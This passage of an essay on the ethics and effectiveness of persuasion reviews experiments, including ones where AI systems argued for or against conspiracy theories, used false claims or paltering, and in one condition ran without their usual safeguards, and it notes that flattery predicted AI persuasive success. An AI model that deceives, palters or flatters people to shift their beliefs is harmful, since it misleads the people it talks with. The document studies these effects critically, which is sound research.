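The experiments are also a poor test of whether threat matters, because talking to a machine, with no friend watching and no risk of losing face, may feel unthreatening from the start. *Just the Facts* cites an experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since the exchange was still courteous and private. Arguments without stories had no detectable effect in the immigration canvass,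 but those canvassers had five minutes on a doorstep, and the researchers measured opinions days or months later.

The participants in all these studies were paid, and most read what the AI wrote. So these experiments, like the video calls in the trial by Santoro and colleagues, can't show whether respect makes people more willing to listen to a persuader.

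## Whether truth helps a persuader, and what makes persuasion legitimate

When AI systems talked people out of conspiracy theories, nearly all the factual claims they made were true. Prediction 4, that a true case persuades no better than a false one, implies that invented facts would have worked just as well. If so, evidence can change people's minds without making them more likely to be right.

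### Methods that work for either side

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued against this pessimism in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He sorts ways of winning people over by whether they serve every side equally well, and calls those that do symmetric weapons. A punch hurts as much whoever throws it. If a health agency makes a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos. The side with the better film-makers wins whether or not it is right, so, he writes, "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence".

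He calls reasoned debate an asymmetric weapon because the side that is right will usually have stronger evidence and more experts to cite. He admits that debate is slow and works only on people willing to talk in good faith. But a small advantage that always favours the truth adds up over many conversations, while victories won by better film-making should roughly cancel out.

Alexander counts a conversation as debate only if two people choose to talk, keep to one question, have no audience to impress, and accept that the other might be right. Little political argument meets these conditions, so he thinks people who say debate has failed are judging something hardly anyone has tried.

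The argument is weakest where it relies on premises, because valid reasoning from false premises can lead to a false conclusion. Debate therefore favours the truth only if someone involved can tell which premises are false. The listener often can't do this in a short conversation on an unfamiliar subject.

Alexander later raised another difficulty in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). On some questions, he argues, the easy arguments mostly favour the wrong answer, and the arguments for the right answer take longer to follow. For example, he thinks the United States should pay members of Congress far more, at a cost of about two dollars per taxpayer, because slightly better decisions would repay the expense many times over. He expects to lose that argument on television to anyone who mentions single mothers living on the minimum wage. On such questions, more debate would lead people away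 from the truth unless they also had more time or knowledge.

### Whether the listener can persuade back

The anonymous LessWrong reviewer of McRaney's book applies Alexander's term to deep canvassing, street epistemology and similar methods. The reviewer argues that persuaders who ask for someone's reasons have to listen to the answers, which gives the other person a chance to change the persuader's mind. If both people can change their minds, the one with better reasons should win more often.

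The readers who compared these methods to missionary work had a strong objection to this argument, and the reviewer accepted it. One pointed out that Jehovah's Witnesses often say they are willing to change their own minds, and that they have gained many members. Another mentioned Mormons. The two churches' doctrines contradict each other, so at least one must be winning converts to false beliefs through friendly conversation.

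Listening also gives the other person a real chance only if the persuader would act on a good objection. A canvasser's organisation has already decided what to campaign for, and a missionary who comes home with doubts must answer to a church. One reader put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 35% and thought argument alone was unlikely to lower that estimate to 5%, the point at which working on other risks would seem equally worthwhile.

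Another problem with questioning methods is that they test how well people can defend a belief, and many people can't defend their true beliefs. Most people who accept that the Earth goes round the Sun would struggle to prove it, so a skilled questioner who thought otherwise might lower their confidence. A fair test of whether truth helps a persuader would train people on both sides of a question with a known answer, pair opponents, and measure how far each side moved the other.

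### An AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of this kind, with 3,996 Americans and AI systems that argue instead of asking questions. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Because participants started out unsure, with an average belief of about 55 in the first study, their belief had similar room to rise or fall. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

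The first three studies used versions of the same model, GPT-4o.

| Version of the AI | People | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Clearly false claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without its usual safeguards, allowed to use false claims | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard, allowed to use false claims | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% / 4.5% |
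| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first two studies, the AI moved people about as far towards the theory as away from it. The estimates make an average truth advantage of more than about 1 point unlikely in the first study, and more than about 4 points unlikely in the second. Participants also thought the AI's arguments were stronger and contained more new information when it promoted a theory.

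Truth did have an advantage in producing large changes. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points in that direction, while 7% of those who heard the case for it moved that far towards it. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern after the fact, but it also appeared in the fourth study.

Telling the AI to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but had little effect on how well it argued against them. This was partly because it failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as the standard version's.

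It could do this because true statements can mislead. For instance, someone who wants to convince people that aircraft spray them with chemicals can truthfully say that the US Army once released chemicals over American cities to study how they spread, and leave out that the trails behind aircraft are mostly ice. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. Checking each claim won't catch it, because each one is true.

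After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The AI's effect was therefore reversible, at least under favourable conditions. The correction came within minutes, addressed exactly what the person had just heard, and included an admission of deception. Corrections outside experiments seldom have any of these advantages.

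In the fourth study, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models and wrote a social media post about their theory before and after. Three of the models could still persuade in both directions, but GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead. Across the four models, conversations against a theory lowered the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Conversations in favour raised it by at most 9 points with any model. People may worry about their reputation when they post, and so hold a claim to a higher standard before repeating it than before believing it. However, the posts were hypothetical and nobody published them.

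### Listeners who already know something

A simple count of successes can overstate how much truth helps a persuader. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people took a two-choice quiz while a partner tried to steer them to the right or the wrong answer. Both sides could earn money by succeeding. Quiz takers gave the answer a human partner wanted 85% of the time when it was right and 35% when it was wrong. With the AI system Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the partner, the figures were 89% and 46%.

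But many people would have answered correctly without any help. If people working alone got 72% of the questions right, a partner whom everyone ignored would appear to succeed 72% of the time when steering towards the truth and 28% of the time when steering away from it. Compared with those baselines, Claude would have moved people 17 points towards the truth and 18 points away from it, so truth would give it no advantage. The human partners would have moved people 13 points towards the truth and 7 away from it.

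Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided this problem by focusing on people who initially disagreed with their adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who had been told which answer to defend.

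In the first two experiments, the last conversation dealt with a question the participant felt unsure of, and the AI persuaded about as many people when it defended the wrong answer as when it defended the right one. In the fourth experiment, participants started out confident. Human advisers persuaded 65% of them when defending the right answer but only 33% when defending the wrong one. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, respectively, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

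Jones and colleagues then combined the AI conversations from all four experiments. They estimated that truth gave the AI an advantage of about 1 percentage point with a listener who was 50% confident and about 17 points with one who was 90% confident. Nearly all of this came from people who were confident and right, because they were harder to talk out of their answer. People who were confident and wrong were persuaded almost as readily as people who were unsure.

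Truth therefore helped mainly when listeners already knew something that a false argument had to contradict. Conversation also mattered. In the third experiment, truth had no advantage when the AI stated an answer without giving reasons, even though the participants were confident. These results support Alexander's view that discussion exposes the weaknesses of a false case, but also limit it, because people are most likely to seek advice when they are unsure.

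People may be more persuasive when they argue for the truth partly because lying is hard. When human advisers had to argue against their own answer, they persuaded 74% of listeners if the assigned answer was right and 26% if it was wrong. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a gap that could be due to chance. An honest person who is mistaken may be more persuasive than a liar, which is a reason not to rely on sincerity as a sign of truth.

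Listeners were also poor at learning whom to trust. In the second experiment, nobody told participants whether their answers were right. An AI that had defended the wrong answer four times in a row persuaded 89% of them, compared with 90% for one that had been right every time. The gap was much larger when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The questions were puzzles with little emotional weight, and the researchers measured beliefs only immediately afterwards, so the results may not carry over to politics or religion.

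### Hearing the other side, and adding rhetoric

The persuaders in these experiments had no opponent, whereas Alexander's argument is about debate between two sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development. Some then read a debate in which two copies of the same AI system defended opposite statements in three short turns each, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Others saw a single AI argue for one statement, which might be true or false, and their accuracy hardly changed, from 51% to 49%.

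This fits Alexander's claim, though the advantage is modest. Guessing would give 50%, and the people who read the debate started below that, so some of their gain may only be a return towards 50%. The two debaters were also equally skilled, which rarely happens in public life. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase, from 51% to 58%, could easily be due to chance.

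Alexander expects rhetoric to favour neither side, but some techniques may favour false claims. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Nohlen, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland read true and false statements about climate change. Some statements used one of seven common techniques, including loaded language, name-calling and the claim that everyone already agrees. Overall, the techniques lowered agreement, mainly with the true statements.

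The effect depended on the technique. Appeals to authority and arguments that falsely present only two options increased agreement with false statements relative to true ones. Name-calling and stock phrases that cut off discussion reduced agreement with both kinds. Someone defending the scientific view may therefore lose support by using techniques like these. The experiment did not test the kind of stories that worked in door-to-door conversations.

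The evidence for prediction 4 is therefore strongest when one skilled speaker addresses an uncertain listener who can't check what they hear, and weaker when the listener knows something about the subject or hears the other side respond.

### What separates persuasion from manipulation

If a dishonest speaker can often do as well as an honest one, success is little evidence of whether the speaker treated the listener fairly. Plato raised this problem in the *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC. Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, boasts that he has talked patients into accepting surgery after his brother, a doctor, failed to. He also claims that a trained speaker could beat a doctor if a crowd were choosing a public physician. Socrates gets him to admit that this works only on people who know nothing about medicine, and argues that such a speaker gives them belief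 without knowledge.

Gorgias says that nobody should blame a boxing teacher when a pupil hits his own father, and the same goes for teachers of rhetoric. In Alexander's terms, he concedes that rhetoric is a symmetric weapon. Socrates compares rhetoric to cookery that passes itself off as medicine, because it aims to please people rather than do them good.

The story of the patients is awkward for Socrates, because they presumably needed the surgery. But Gorgias could still have manipulated them, even if he led them to a true conclusion, because manipulation doesn't depend on whether the persuader happens to be right. A doctor who invents a statistic to promote a treatment has deceived the patient even if the treatment works, whereas a doctor who sincerely recommends a treatment that later turns out to be useless has only made a mistake.

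Requiring each statement to be true isn't enough either, because a persuader can mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. A better test is whether persuaders offer reasons they think bear on the question and leave the listener able to weigh them. This rules out inventing evidence and hiding a fact that would obviously change the listener's mind.

A practical version of the test is to ask whether the method would still work if the listener knew about it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told some believers in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and this did not detectably weaken its effect. Flattery might not work if the listener were told about it. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the only tactic in an AI's opening message that predicted success, although they did not assign it at random.

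### Respect for another person's reason

Some philosophers think that trying to persuade people can be a form of respect. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) defines persuasion as giving someone reasons in order to change their mind on a moral matter. He treats this as an essential way to recognise that the other person can reason. In his view, someone who gives up on an opponent, or tries only to outvote them, fails to recognise this.

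Colin Marshall, who supervised the dissertation, develops a similar idea for general readers in *Just Hear Me Out* (2026). He argues for what he calls civil persuasion, which rests on respect and compassion and avoids tricks. His examples include the social reformer Jane Addams, the television presenter Fred Rogers and Daryl Davis, a Black musician who befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan. His earlier article, *Respectful Persuasion Is a Relay Race, Not a Solo Sprint*, draws on Immanuel Kant's idea of respect, and its title suggests that persuaders shouldn't expect to change someone's mind alone.

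Marshall also takes the opposite worry seriously in an article called "Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful", meaning disrespectful at first sight. The worry is understandable, because people who try to change a neighbour's vote have usually already decided that the neighbour is wrong, and they may treat the conversation as a means to an end.

The publisher describes Marshall's method as both ethical and effective. The experiments only partly support the claim that it is effective, since Santoro and colleagues found that good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but did not change more minds. That finding doesn't weaken the moral case for respect. If respect were only a technique, a persuader would have to drop it whenever a trial found that contempt worked better.

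McRaney advises persuaders to ask themselves, before they begin, why they want to change this person's mind. The LessWrong reviewer phrases this as asking what their goals are and whether their reason is a good one. An honest answer might be that they want to win, look clever, or stop feeling embarrassed by a relative. Persuaders often suspect similar motives in people who disagree with them. But people with good motives can still be mistaken, as a sincere missionary may be despite having an excellent reason for wanting to save a soul. Persuaders therefore also need to ask what evidence would show that the other person is right.

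### Arguing from values one doesn't hold

Moral reframing is a hard case for any rule about honesty, because a liberal might tell a conservative that protecting forests is a patriotic duty while caring little about patriotism. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose a message to persuade conservatives to be more pro-environmental, either one that appealed to conservative values or one that appealed to liberal values. Most (73%) chose the conservative message because they expected it to work. Those who refused it said they needed to stay true to their own beliefs and values. Whichever message they chose, participants generally felt that the liberal one was more consistent with their integrity.

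Their discomfort has some basis, but it applies to some reframed arguments more than others. Someone who believes a policy would protect the country's land can honestly say, "You care about the country's land, and this policy would protect it," because the statement makes no claim about the speaker's own values. Saying "as a patriot, I can't bear to see our land ruined" is a lie if the speaker doesn't feel that way. The first version also passes the disclosure test, since the listener loses nothing by learning that the speaker has different reasons.

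The study measured which message people would choose for an imaginary audience. In a real conversation, a listener can ask whether the speaker believes the argument, and a persuader who only pretended to must then admit it or lie again.

### When explaining resistance replaces answering it

The advice to understand why people resist assumes that they are wrong to resist. Plato's *Gorgias* has an early example of this problem. Near the end, the politician Callicles admits that Socrates seems to speak well but says he isn't quite convinced. Socrates replies that Callicles resists because he loves the people, and that he would be persuaded if they went over the same questions more often and more thoroughly. Socrates doesn't ask whether Callicles might have noticed a flaw in the argument.

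Modern psychology offers many more diagnoses. A persuader can attribute an objection to dissonance, reactance, group identity or fear. The diagnosis may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the objection is sound. For example, 20 patients might complain about a new drug. All of them dislike being told what to do, and five have also noticed a real side effect. A doctor who attributes the complaints to reactance describes all 20 patients correctly but misses the side effect that five of them reported.

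If a motive is equally common among people who are right and people who are wrong, its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so finding it should not change the persuader's confidence. A persuader who still treats the motive as a reason to discount the objection can explain away any future disagreement. "They're just defensive" then protects the persuader's belief just as "the agency is lying" protects a suspicious patient's.

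Persuaders are wrong often enough for this to matter. In a study by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. The study deliberately used questions that people tend to get wrong, so the figure would be lower for everyday beliefs, but confidence was clearly a poor guide to accuracy. People who write about resistance to facts have made mistakes too. Alexander's 2017 essay criticises the journalist Tim Harford for using Nyhan and Reifler's early work to argue that facts can backfire, without mentioning that larger tests had already cast doubt on that work. Alexander adds that anyone who believes half the population is immune to facts should worry about being in that half.

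He also warns against taking vaccine refusal as the model for all disagreement, because it is a rare case in which one side is plainly right. He compares treating it as typical to designing a legal system solely to deal with cranks. Much of the research on resistance concerns vaccines, conspiracy theories and climate change, where researchers can be confident about the facts. Its methods may be harmful when people apply them to questions on which economists disagree, such as the minimum wage.

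People can also be right without being able to say why. Alexander, who treats autistic patients, writes that it is easy to argue them into admitting they have no good reason for repetitive movements such as hand-flapping. The patients then avoid the psychiatrist who won the argument and keep making the movements, which seem to help them in ways most of them can't explain. Treating a weak defence as proof of a mistaken belief does harm in cases like this, and questioning methods are especially good at revealing weak defences.

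Alexander's own work as a therapist offers a better model. When a patient believes that everyone hates her, Alexander usually expects the belief to be false. They test it together, for example by having her predict what her boyfriend will say if she asks him, then asking him. Very occasionally, after weeks of this, Alexander concludes that people really do dislike the patient, and changes the treatment to help her with social skills or finding better friends.

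The empathetic refutational interview is designed to treat the patient's claim as a misconception before the conversation starts, so it gives the doctor no chance to discover that the patient is right. That assumption is usually fair for vaccine myths. But a patient who reports a bad reaction to an earlier dose may be giving the doctor medical information, which the doctor should check before deciding what to correct.
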